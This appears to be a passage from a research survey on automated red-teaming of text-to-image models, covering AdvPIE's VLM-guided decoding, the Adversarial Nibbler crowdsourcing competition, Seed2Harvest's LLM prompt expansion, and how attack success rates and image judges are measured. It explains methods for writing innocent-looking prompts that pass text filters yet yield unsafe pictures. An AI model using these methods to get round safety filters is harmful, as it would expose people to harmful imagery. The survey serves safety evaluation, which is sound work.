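The printed instructions to Gemma also contain an apparent error. They define a text score of 1 as completely safe and −1 as completely unsafe, the reverse of what the formula needs. If the program used those scores unchanged, the rainy commute would get 0.46 and the crowd under umbrellas 0.90, and the search would favor open requests. The program may reverse the sign first, but the paper doesn't mention this.

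### How scores change the writer's words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. AdvPIE adjusts these scores before the writer selects a token, a technique Ma and colleagues call Cumulative Adversarial Decoding.

After each round, the program assigns the prompt's combined score to every token in the prompt, then averages each token's scores over the run so far. A positive average makes the token more likely in later prompts, and a negative one makes it less likely. The program scales each change to the spread of the values the writer gives to possible tokens at that step, so the change is large enough to affect word choice but small enough to keep the sentence readable.

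In the umbrella example, "rainy" would appear mostly in prompts that worked and get a high average, while "sunny" would get a low one. "Street" would appear in both kinds of prompt and get an average in between. The averages are much less informative early in a run. After a single success, every word of the prompt has the same score, including words that had nothing to do with the umbrellas. The program can tell the words apart only when the writer uses them in different combinations, and a run in the main experiments has only 20 rounds.

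Without a limit, this process would reinforce itself. A token from a successful prompt would appear more often, later prompts containing it would succeed, and its average would stay high. Perez and colleagues' reward-trained writer collapsed in this way, repeating a single question. AdvPIE therefore reduces a token's advantage as the writer reuses it. With the published setting, the advantage falls to half after two uses and to a fifth after eight, if the count in the formula refers to past uses. It never becomes a penalty, so the writer can still use the token at its normal rate. Tokens with negative averages keep their full penalty however often they appear.

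This discourages repeated words, but the writer can still describe the same scene in different words. The paper includes three complete runs, and in each, the prompts soon settle on a single situation. One run starts with a parent preparing a child for a doctor's visit. The first revision introduces a frightening medical procedure, and almost every later prompt returns to an operation that has gone wrong. Twenty prompts from such a run can produce many successes but reveal only one kind of failure.

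### How the test worked

Ma and colleagues used 11 categories of harm: the seven from I2P, plus deception, politics, public health and spam. GPT-4o wrote 30 safe seed prompts related to each category. Each seed started a run of 20 rounds with three pictures per round, for a total of 600 prompts and up to 1,800 pictures per category.

A prompt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool passed it and an image judge flagged at least one of its three pictures. AdvPIE's success rate is the share of all prompts that succeeded, while FGPI's is the share of seeds that led to at least one success, so the two rates are not comparable.

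The targets were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-schnell, two safety-trained versions of older Stable Diffusion models and a commercial Stable Diffusion service. AdvPIE had the highest average success rate in nearly every comparison with reruns of Groot, ART and FLIRT, under three image judges and in a human evaluation.

In a longer test on the safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate fell slightly at first, then rose until about round 250 and leveled off. The rise is better evidence of learning than FGPI's rising totals, because AdvPIE continues after a success and counts every prompt, so extra attempts alone would not change its rate. But the rate would also rise if the writer found one scene that worked and kept reusing it, as it did in the printed runs.

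### What each part contributes

Ma and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran this ablation only on sexual content, with the safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the results with Gemma as the image judge. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of prompts passing the text filter that produced unsafe pictures.

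| Version | Passed the text filter | Success rate, all prompts | Unsafe pictures among prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8% | 37.7% | 69% |
| Without written reasons | 47.2% | 30.5% | 65% |
| Without any structured feedback | 48.3% | 27.3% | 57% |
| Without altered word selection | 45.2% | 24.5% | 54% |
| With reasons but without score-based guidance | 37.8% | 21.8% | 58% |

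"Structured feedback" covers everything the writer receives from Gemma's assessments. "Score-based guidance" covers the examples of past successes and the comparison of the last two rounds. Ma and colleagues attribute the effect of score-based guidance mainly to the examples, but they removed the examples and the comparison together, so the ablation doesn't show how much each contributes.

Surprisingly, the last row shows that a writer given reasons without guidance did worse than one given no structured feedback. It did worse because far fewer of its prompts passed the filter. Among prompts that passed, the two versions led to unsafe pictures about equally often, 58% and 57% of the time (last column).

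A likely explanation is that a reason names the harm. If Gemma writes that a picture is safe because it contains no umbrellas, the simplest revision is to ask for umbrellas, and the filter blocks that request. The examples counteract this by giving the writer prompts that led to a harmful picture and, in this test, had presumably passed the filter. With examples present, adding reasons to the guidance raised the success rate from 30.5% to 37.7%.

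Detailed feedback has also helped in other searches. In an experiment on improving prompts for a text task, *optimize_anything* (2026) compared using a single overall score with using separate scores for each aspect of the answer. With separate scores, the search reached the same level after about 100 trials instead of 600, and its final test score was 86.3 instead of 82.5. The gain came from showing the model which aspect to fix. AdvPIE's results also show that a model with no example to follow may identify what to fix but make the wrong change.

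### What the picture alone can do

Ma and colleagues conclude from the drop to 27.3% without structured feedback that visual cues alone are not enough for the writer. The result supports this, and the drop would probably have been larger with the picture alone, because that version still used Gemma's scores to adjust the writer's word selection. They did not test a version that removed both the feedback and this adjustment. The ablation also doesn't show whether the picture is useful, because the writer saw it in every version.

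Research on improving harmless pictures includes more direct comparisons. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of rewriting prompts for Google's Imagen 3, scoring each picture from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the details of the original request. On two sets of difficult prompts, the original wording scored 0.826 and 0.772. A single rewrite by a language model that saw no picture scored 0.855 and 0.815. A method that showed a VLM its latest picture and let it revise the prompt, with up to eight pictures per request, scored 0.859 and 0.806. By this measure, repeated revision based on the pictures was about as good as a single rewrite without them. However, in direct comparisons of finished pictures, the repeated-revision method was the strongest rival to the paper's own system, so the score may have missed some improvements.

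Wan and colleagues' system did better, at 0.921 and 0.882. It uses specific questions to find what a picture lacks and builds on the best picture so far. In their ablation, building on the best picture instead of the latest one improved the results. Past successes also helped in AdvPIE, but this ablation isolates their effect more cleanly.

The benefit of seeing pictures may also depend on training. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt rewriting with and without feedback from generated pictures. With feedback, an untrained VLM with 8 billion parameters did better on three of five quality measures and worse on the other two. After the same model was trained to assess pictures and revise prompts, feedback improved all five measures slightly. AdvPIE's writer is about the same size and has no such training. Fine-tuning it, as Xu and colleagues did for FGPI, might make the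 picture more useful.

One possible cause is language bias, VLMs' tendency to rely on text when it conflicts with the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes cases in which expectations from the underlying language model determine the answer even though the image contradicts them. AdvPIE's writer receives its previous prompt alongside the image, so it could base its revision on that prompt and overlook what the target model actually produced. A written description puts the image's contents into text, which such a model may use more readily.

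### How far one category can support these findings

Each rate in the ablation comes from 600 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the ten-point gap between the full system and the version without structured feedback would be almost four standard errors, and the gap between that version and the one with reasons but no guidance would be just over two. But the prompts come from only 30 runs, and each prompt builds on the earlier ones in its run. A moderate correlation of 0.2 between prompts in the same run would reduce the gaps to about 1.8 and 1 standard errors. Ma and colleagues report no error bars. Structured feedback is fairly likely but not certain to help, and the surprising last row could be due to chance.

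Gemma both guided the search and scored these results, but its mistakes are a smaller concern here because LLaVA Guard, an image judge that had no role in the search, ranked the five versions in the same order. LLaVA Guard scored the full system at 36.7% and the version without guidance at 21.3%.

The ablation also uses the same target, text filter and judges throughout, so it avoids many of the mismatched comparisons that *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticizes in claims about which attack works best. It is less clear whether the results hold for other harms and models.

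The target had been trained against the harm being tested, using the method in *AlignGuard* (2024). Liu, Chen and colleagues generated pairs of similar scenes, one harmful and one safe, and trained the image generator to prefer the safe version. They did this separately for categories including sexual content, then merged the results into one model. Feedback may matter more against such a model because simple prompts fail more often. By contrast, AdvPIE's public-health category defines harm to include any content about preventing or treating disease. An ordinary vaccination poster could therefore count as a violation before the writer changed anything, leaving feedback little to add.

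Sexual content was also unusually favorable to AdvPIE on this model. With Gemma, its success rate was 37.7%, compared with 21.8% for the best of the three rival methods. This was AdvPIE's widest lead in any category, and at least one rival did better in nine of the other ten. On the commercial Stable Diffusion service, sexual content was AdvPIE's weakest category, at 15.5%. An ablation on that service, or on a category where AdvPIE trailed, could rank the components differently.

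## Adversarial Nibbler and Seed2Harvest: expanding prompts written by people

ART, FGPI and AdvPIE use models to generate prompts, while Adversarial Nibbler, the competition that supplied part of FGPI's training data, collected prompts written by people. Seed2Harvest uses language models to expand each of those human-written prompts into 28 more, without using any images in the process.

### How the competition worked

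*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Anyone could join. In total, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted something. Website traffic suggests that over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. The rewards were a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop.

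A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. If none was harmful, the participant could change the prompt and try again. Otherwise, they selected a harmful picture and recorded their strategy, what the picture really showed, the kind of harm and the group it targeted.

Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, and five of them rated each prompt-image pair. Participants earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, plus a bonus for variety. Each rating took about five minutes, so labeling the 1,518 submitted pairs took roughly 630 hours.

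A few sources dominated the entries. One participant tried 7,161 prompts and submitted 37% of the pairs, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of that person's entries. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, filtered I2P to find the prompts they contributed. They removed every prompt containing a word on Midjourney's list of banned terms, then kept those with at least a 50% chance of producing an inappropriate picture. This left about 1,100 prompts, which were also written by people, but not for a red-team test.

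### What the classifiers and raters missed

Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' majority labels with the labels from several proprietary image classifiers. The table sorts pictures by the kinds of harm that at least two raters saw in them.

| Kind of harm | Pictures | Share of unsafe pictures the classifiers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 805 | 99.5% |
| Violence | 259 | 59% |
| Other | 96 | 33% |
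| Hate | 12 | 30% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 24% |

The last two rows are based on very few pictures, but the drop from sexual content to violence is large and well supported. Stable Diffusion's own checker caught only 40% of the unsafe pictures overall.

The raters often disagreed with the participants as well. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, and a majority of raters agreed about three of them. For sexual content, a majority agreed about 769 of the 821 pictures reported. Quaye and colleagues think that personal background strongly affects what people see as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Some participants may also have submitted weak cases to try to earn points.

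In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 Nibbler pairs to 637 people, recruited evenly from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement among raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favored pairs that divided earlier raters. Black raters tended to give higher harm scores than White raters, and women higher scores than men, but both differences were modest.

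Nibbler was meant to collect innocent prompts, but its raters considered 48% of them unsafe. The text classifiers had passed about two-thirds of those. The share of submissions that combined a safe prompt with an unsafe picture was about 31% by the raters' labels and 53% by the classifiers'. The raters saw each picture before they judged its prompt, which may have made some prompts look worse to them.

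### Local knowledge and its price

The main argument for using people is that they know what causes offense where they live. Nibbler's second round focused on sub-Saharan Africa, where 83 of its 111 participants lived. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because of local beliefs linking cats to witchcraft.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures from students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. In some pictures, Western fast food replaced regional dishes, and the Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena, her traditional instrument. When a participant asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep.

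The automated systems would rarely catch these failures. A VLM may well be able to recognize a veena, but none of the seven I2P categories would prompt it to report the guitar. A detector of nudity or gore would pass the picture, so a writer guided by that detector would have no reason to look for similar ones. It is less clear whether every such picture is a safety failure. For example, Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do about omens.

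*Going PLACES* gathered 17 times as many pairs as Nibbler's first round, which weakens the usual objection that crowdsourcing is slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues write that Nibbler "inherently lacks scalability", and Quaye and colleagues themselves consider a collection 100 times larger infeasible. Each university in *Going PLACES* had 12 weeks to collect 5,000 prompts, and participants earned $120 to $150 on average. For the 524 participants the researchers could identify, that comes to $3 to $4 per unique prompt, excluding supervisors, workshops and staff.

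The work can strain participants. Nibbler's organizers offered advice on handling traumatic images and encouraged people to take breaks, but they did not measure the psychological effects. In *Going PLACES*, the organizers paid for a counselor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. That shows considerable demand for support, but not how many students the work harmed.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that there is little direct research on these effects, and compares red-teaming to content moderation and emergency response. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and a routine for leaving the attacker's role behind after each session.

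### How Seed2Harvest expands the prompts

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, wanted to keep people's ideas while leaving most of the writing to machines. They began with 6,105 Nibbler prompts from four rounds and removed duplicates, which left 3,748. The sexual category had about eight times as many prompts as the hate category, so they balanced the set by choosing 250 seeds each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, from as many participants as possible.

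The researchers then read the participants' notes on how the prompts worked and identified seven strategies. Three rely on ambiguous or indirect meaning, one on grammar that image models misread, two on changing the people or places mentioned, and one on objects that look alike. In the umbrella example, the researchers might notice that several people succeeded by describing the weather and make that a strategy for other scenes.

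Four language models wrote the new prompts: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each received a seed, the kind of harm it had produced and one strategy, and wrote five variants. That gave 20 candidates per strategy. A program sorted the candidates into four clusters by meaning and kept one from each, so the final count was

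7 strategies × 4 prompts = 28 prompts per seed

The clustering removes near-duplicates but doesn't test whether a prompt works. From 1,000 seeds, the researchers obtained 27,650 of the 28,000 prompts they aimed for, because the language models refused some requests. Five image generators, the same as those in Nibbler's first round or closely related to them, each produced one picture per prompt, for about 138,000 pictures. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing time, compared with months for the competition.

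### Success rates

*From Seed to Harvest* compares the expanded set with the human seeds and with two sets that language models wrote, one from the seeds alone and one from the strategies alone. The middle columns give the share of pictures that each classifier flagged.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion checker | Q16 | Different places | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
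| People | 1,000 | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Models, seeds only | 1,000 | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Models, strategies only | 1,050 | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Models, seeds and strategies | 27,650 | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

The researchers say the expanded prompts had success rates comparable to the human prompts' and more consistent than the other machine-written sets'. That claim depends heavily on the 36.3% average from Stable Diffusion's checker, which conflicts with the paper's appendix. The appendix gives results for three of the five generators and describes the other two as nearly identical to ones it includes. All three rates for that checker are below 9%, so the average can't be 36.3%. The appendix's NudeNet and Q16 rates are also all higher than the averages in the table. If the appendix is correct, the expanded prompts did about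 as well as the human ones on NudeNet and Q16, and worse on the checker.

The comparison also favors the human prompts. Their rates come from pictures that participants had picked as harmful, while the rates for the expanded set include every picture. A fairer test would have generated new pictures from the original prompts. On the other hand, *From Seed to Harvest* reports no text check, and some of the new prompts it prints are openly suggestive. Its success rates therefore include unsafe pictures whether or not the prompt was safe.

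The classifiers are another weakness. In the expanded set, NudeNet flagged 36% of the pictures from sexual seeds and 31% of those from hate seeds, so its flags depend little on the type of harm in the seed. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the same two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, on pictures from DALL·E 3, NudeNet caught only 8% of the pictures that people had labeled as explicit nudity, and only 27% of Q16's flags were correct.

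The automatic scores are almost useless for identifying stereotypes. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker mainly detect sexual content, and Q16 flagged only 6% of the pictures from bias seeds. Seed2Harvest can generate many variations of a participant's prompt about a local stereotype, but someone who understands the stereotype still has to review the results.

### More places, but not necessarily more knowledge

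The expanded set includes 535 places, compared with 58 in the human set. Entropy, which also accounts for how evenly the mentions are spread, rises from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179.

Much of the increase in places could come from size, because the expanded set has nearly 28 times as many prompts. The set written from seeds alone allows a fairer comparison because it has the same number of prompts as the human set. It names 186 places, so language models add geographic variety at equal size. The paper could have isolated the effect of the strategies by counting the places in a random sample of 1,000 prompts from the expanded set.

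One of the seven strategies also tells the language models to change or add places and spread them across continents, so a high count of places partly reflects this instruction. Such substitutions can still be useful. Schramowski and colleagues found that changing only the country in a prompt exposed a large difference in nudity. But a prompt can name a country without reflecting any local knowledge. *From Seed to Harvest* acknowledges that language models learn mostly from English text and may fill gaps with stereotypes.

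*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to seed prompts from Nibbler, I2P and a third collection, CoPro. It reports about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average, with success rates again comparable to those of the human prompts. An earlier version of the method, in *Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation* (Quaye, 2024), used only two strategies and kept about 72% of the human prompts' failure rate.

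### What expansion without pictures can show

Seed2Harvest generates pictures only after it has finished writing all the prompts, so the pictures can't influence the prompts. Its results don't show that a red-team system can do without an image reader, because it starts with seeds from people who learned from the pictures their prompts produced. In Nibbler's first round, these people tried about ten different prompts for every one they submitted, and saw up to 12 pictures for each attempt.

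The set written from strategies alone comes closer to a test without image feedback, because the language models had no successful prompt to imitate. It still relies on some feedback, since the strategies came from prompts that had worked. NudeNet flagged more pictures from this set than from any other, while the other two classifiers flagged fewer than in the human set.

Comparing Seed2Harvest's scores with FGPI's wouldn't answer the question either, because FGPI needs only one success per seed, while Seed2Harvest counts every picture. If each picture had an independent 11.7% chance of a Q16 flag, 28 prompts on a single generator would produce at least one flag for about 97% of seeds, even without any learning.

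Expansion without feedback also can't detect that a seed has stopped working. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that developers of current commercial generators have often blocked human-written seeds that used to succeed. Seed2Harvest would still write 28 variants of such a seed, whereas a system that checks the generated images could abandon it after a few failures.

A direct test would compare two versions of the method with the same language models, seeds, strategies and number of pictures. One version would write all 28 prompts at once, and the other would write seven at a time, looking at the resulting pictures before continuing. Human raters would judge both sets without knowing which was which. If the first version did equally well, the new pictures would add nothing to what Nibbler's participants had already learned from their own.

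## How success is counted, and why the papers disagree

Published attack success rates for these systems range from about 10% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from how the papers count success. They differ in which prompts they include, how many images they generate per prompt, when they end a run, and who or what classifies an image as unsafe.

The table applies five papers' rules for counting success to the same hypothetical generator. Each image has a 10% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, and every prompt passes the text check.

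| System | What the rate counts | Must the prompt look safe? | Pictures per count | Score on the imaginary generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Prompts | No | 1 | 10% |
| Seed2Harvest | Pictures | No | 1 | 10% |
| AdvPIE | Prompts | Yes | 3 | 27% |
| ART | Prompts | Yes | 5 | 41% |
| FGPI | Seeds | Yes | Up to 20 | 88% |

FGPI's 20 pictures are five for the seed and five for each of up to three rewrites.

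### Safe prompts or all prompts

*ART* gives two success rates for each method, one as a share of the prompts that passed the text judges and one as a share of all prompts. For Groot's prompts in the sexual category, the rates are 100% and 6%, because only 2 of the 33 prompts passed and both led to a flagged picture. Two successes out of two are weak evidence of a high rate, since a method with a true rate of 16% would produce that result about one time in 40.

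Whether success is counted among safe prompts or among all prompts can reverse a ranking. In the violence category, Groot's success rate is higher than ART's among safe prompts (95% to 78%) but lower among all prompts (58% to 73%). The rate among safe prompts better measures how often the generator fails once a text filter has let a prompt through, while the rate among all prompts better measures the test's efficiency, because a blocked prompt is wasted effort.

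Some papers count successful pictures rather than successful prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran RPG-RT, a system that adapts a language model to one target, on DALL·E 3. According to NudeNet, 17 of the 33 prompts succeeded, or 52%. Their own judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria that they had checked against human labels, confirmed 3 of 990 pictures, or 0.3%. The first percentage is a share of prompts and the second is a share of pictures. If each prompt produced 30 pictures, the three confirmed ones came from one, two or three prompts, so the success rate per prompt was between 3% and 9%. NudeNet's rate would then be about 6 to 17 times the judge's, whereas the printed percentages differ by a factor of about 170.

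### Thirty chances to raise a flag

In ART's test, a prompt succeeds if any of six image judges flags any of five pictures. Of the 248 ordinary photo captions that passed the text judges, 16 (6.45%) succeeded by this rule. Very small errors are enough to produce that figure. If each of the 30 checks had the same independent chance *q* of a false alarm, then

1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰ = 0.0645

which gives *q* ≈ 0.22%. Judges that were right about harmless pictures 99.8% of the time would still make one caption in sixteen look dangerous.

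The judges raised 24 flags in 7,440 checks, or 0.32%. If flags at that rate were independent, about 9% of the captions would have received at least one. The real share is lower because the flags cluster. Several judges may flag the same picture, or one judge may flag several pictures from the same caption. Half of the 24 flags came from Q16.

Tests on captions probably understate how often red-team prompts cause false alarms. Q16 flagged about 1% of the caption pictures, whereas Schramowski and colleagues estimated its false-alarm rate at about 9% on pictures from I2P prompts. The settings differed, but a higher rate on I2P pictures makes sense because a crying face in a dark alley is harder to judge than a parked bus. A search for harmful pictures generates many borderline scenes like the alley.

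The criteria for flagging an image can also be broad. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers image generators away from unwanted content, still uses the 2022 rule that an image is inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. NudeNet detects individual body parts, and exposing any one of nine is enough for a flag. These include feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone walking barefoot on a beach could count as a failure of the generator.

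Garbled pictures cause the opposite error, because a generator can get a low attack success rate by failing to understand the prompts. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven open generators 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which is also one of AdvPIE's targets, produced garbled pictures 80% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 99.4% of all the garbled pictures from these prompts as safe. When Leng and colleagues replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still produced garbled pictures 75.5% of the time, so the unsafe words were not the main cause.

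### Every prompt or one success per seed

Suppose two systems each start from ten seeds and write four prompts per seed. The first gets one success from each of eight seeds, and the second gets four from each of five. The first system succeeds on 80% of seeds but only 20% of prompts, while the second succeeds on 50% of both, so their ranking depends on which is counted. A tester who wants to know how many harmful ideas a persistent user could get past the safeguards should count seeds. Counting prompts is better for estimating how many attempts a success takes.

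FGPI counts success by seed or run, but its published totals allow a rough conversion to a success rate per prompt. After three rounds of revision, 438 of the 560 runs without seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (78.2%) had succeeded. Because each run stopped at its first success, Xu and colleagues needed 560 prompts at the start, 370 in round 1, 274 in round 2 and between 122 and 274 in round 3. That makes 1,326 to 1,478 prompts, of which 30% to 33% succeeded.

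By that measure, FGPI falls well below ART, whose paper reports success on 57.9% of all prompts on the same model with a similar panel of judges. But the conversion is unfair to FGPI, which stops a run at its first success. An easy run therefore adds only one success to the count, while a hard run keeps adding failures. ART continues for 50 rounds even after a success, so its easy runs keep adding successes. Putting the two on the same scale would require both papers to publish results for each prompt.

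### Six scores for the same system

Ma and colleagues scored AdvPIE and three rival methods with three automated scorers: Gemma; LLaVA Guard, an open VLM trained to moderate images; and SafeSearch, Google's commercial detector. Three trained annotators also examined 220 prompt-image pairs for each method on each target. The table gives the success rates on FLUX.

| Method | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | All three people | At least two people | At least one person |
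|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 24.3% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| ART | 43.8% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.5% | 23.5% |
| FLIRT | 49.3% | 40.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 30.5% |
| AdvPIE | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |

AdvPIE's success rate on FLUX therefore ranges from 1% to 59%, depending on the judge. AdvPIE ranks first in every column, but Groot moves ahead of ART if one person's opinion is enough to count a success.

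Ma and colleagues attribute SafeSearch's low figures to its cautious detection and its narrow scope, mainly adult and violent content. Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the figures are also low for sexual content, which SafeSearch covers. On the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, SafeSearch counted 3.5% of AdvPIE's prompts in the sexual category as successes, while Gemma counted 37.7% and LLaVA Guard 36.7%. The last two differed much more on self-harm, where Gemma counted 33.5% and LLaVA Guard 8.2%.

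The human figures are lower than Gemma's partly because the human judges applied a stricter test. They judged whether the prompt looked innocent as well as whether the picture was harmful, and some of AdvPIE's prompts openly describe bloodshed even though OpenAI's moderation tool passed them. They also judged each pair of prompt and picture separately, whereas the automated method counts a success if just one of three pictures is harmful.

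The human annotators also disagreed with each other. Averaged across the three human columns, they counted about 17% of AdvPIE's FLUX pairs as successes. If each annotator gave one verdict per pair, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) comes to only about 0.16, which is low even for this field. Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators reached 0.46 to 0.57 on nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 on four other kinds of harm. Ma and colleagues had discussed example cases with their annotators beforehand, so lack of preparation probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

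They conclude that AdvPIE's prompts look benign "yet reliably elicit harmful visual content". An 11.0% success rate by majority vote doesn't support "reliably", but it does support the ranking. ART's rate was 5.5%, a gap of about two standard errors if the pairs are independent, and AdvPIE also led under human judgment on the other three models. The unanimous votes are weak evidence about the ranking, since 2.0% of 220 pairs is about four.

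### When the judge also steers the search

FLIRT uses the same classifiers to choose its examples and to measure its success rate, and FGPI uses its detectors for both purposes too. ART doesn't use its judges during the search, but it had already used three of its six image judges to select its training data. Ma and colleagues write that their success criterion is independent of the judge that guides AdvPIE. LLaVA Guard and SafeSearch are independent of that judge, but Gemma is not.

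A search keeps whatever scores well, including outputs the judge scores wrongly. Kharlapenko and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a curiosity-driven writer with Falconsai's popular open detector of not-safe-for-work pictures. The writer's success rate was 100% according to that detector and 0% according to their calibrated judge.

Researchers who build safeguards have the same difficulty. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) warns of a "circular dependency" when NudeNet both guides image generation and grades the result, and adds two VLMs as outside judges. One of them, GPT-4o, declined to score some pictures, and the researchers counted each refusal as an unsafe picture. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses NudeNet for both jobs, but its safeguard still came out ahead when checked with the Falconsai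 detector. This result is compatible with the same detector's failure in Kharlapenko and colleagues' test, because a detector may have blind spots that pictures rarely hit by chance but that a search aimed at that detector will find.

In the same 2025 paper, Q16's safety scores for violent content had a correlation of 0.943 with GPT-4o's across a range of models and settings. Researchers comparing the safety of two settings would therefore usually get the same answer from either judge. However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the judges flag a similar number of pictures. If one always flagged five times as many as the other, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

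Gemma both steers AdvPIE and judges its results, so AdvPIE's prompts might exploit Gemma's mistakes. If they did, AdvPIE's score should fall further than ART's when LLaVA Guard replaces Gemma as the judge, because Gemma never steered ART. Instead, AdvPIE's rate on FLUX fell by 15% of its value and ART's by 28%, and AdvPIE also lost proportionally less on the other three open models. Its lead over ART therefore doesn't seem to depend on Gemma's errors. Both judges could still share the same errors, which would inflate every method's score without changing the order.

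### How accurate the image judges are

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that people agree with, and recall is the share of truly unsafe pictures that the judge flags. The two together determine how far a measured rate of unsafe pictures is from the true one:

measured rate ÷ true rate = recall ÷ precision

The measured success rate equals the true rate multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision, so a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 triples the rate. The table gives recall divided by precision for Kharlapenko and colleagues' nudity measurements on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and DALL·E 3 and on two Google generators. A value of 1 means the judge gets the total right.

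| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q16 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| InternVL2, an open VLM | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini with written criteria | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

On every generator, NudeNet undercounts violations and InternVL2 overcounts them. Q16 is harder to correct for because it counts five times too many violations on one model and a quarter of the true number on another. Gemini's totals on the OpenAI models are good partly because its false flags and missed violations cancel out. On DALL·E 3, a third of its flags were wrong and it missed 30% of the violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues labeled the pictures themselves and revised Gemini's instructions during pilot runs, so Gemini might score worse against another team's labels.

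Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half the pictures are unsafe, 95% of its flags are correct, and it flags 47.5% of all pictures, close to the true rate of 50%. If only 2% are unsafe, 27% of its flags are correct, and it flags 6.7% of all pictures, more than three times the true rate. A judge that works well on an unguarded Stable Diffusion model can therefore give misleading results on a well-guarded commercial service, even if its error rates stay the same.

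The judges' training is another source of error. *UnsafeBench* (2024) collected 10,000 human-labeled pictures, some of them photographs and other images from the web and some of them AI-generated pictures from Lexica. The generated pictures were noisier and more complex, and their subjects differed, so a classifier trained on photographs has to grade pictures unlike its training data when it is used on an image generator's output. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) criticizes NudeNet and Q16 for having fixed vocabularies that leave out subtler categories such as propaganda, and instead asks a VLM whether a picture falls into any of ten named categories.

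Even recent specialized VLMs miss most pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or a cheerful poster with unsafe medical advice. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five dedicated detectors on 500 such pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. Shieldstral did best and caught 44%. A version of LLaVA Guard, the model that served as AdvPIE's outside judge, caught 1.6%. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% from the picture alone and 43% when it could also read the prompt. Reading the prompt would presumably help less in a test built around innocent-looking prompts.

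GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% of the pictures when it was given a general safety policy. It caught 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues had it check separate conditions for each kind of misuse, such as whether the harmful content was substantial and whether the layout supported it. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures with either set of instructions, although a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. The same team wrote the conditions and designed the categories of harm, so the method may do less well on other researchers' pictures.

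### The same system in different papers

Later papers often rerun earlier systems for comparison. The next table collects the results for Groot, FLIRT and ART. Except in the first row, each figure is the share of all prompts that passed the text check and led to an unsafe picture. The AdvPIE columns use Gemma as the judge.

| | ART's paper | FGPI's paper | AdvPIE's paper, four open models | AdvPIE's paper, commercial service |
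|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groot: prompts that passed the text check | 43.7% | 95.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
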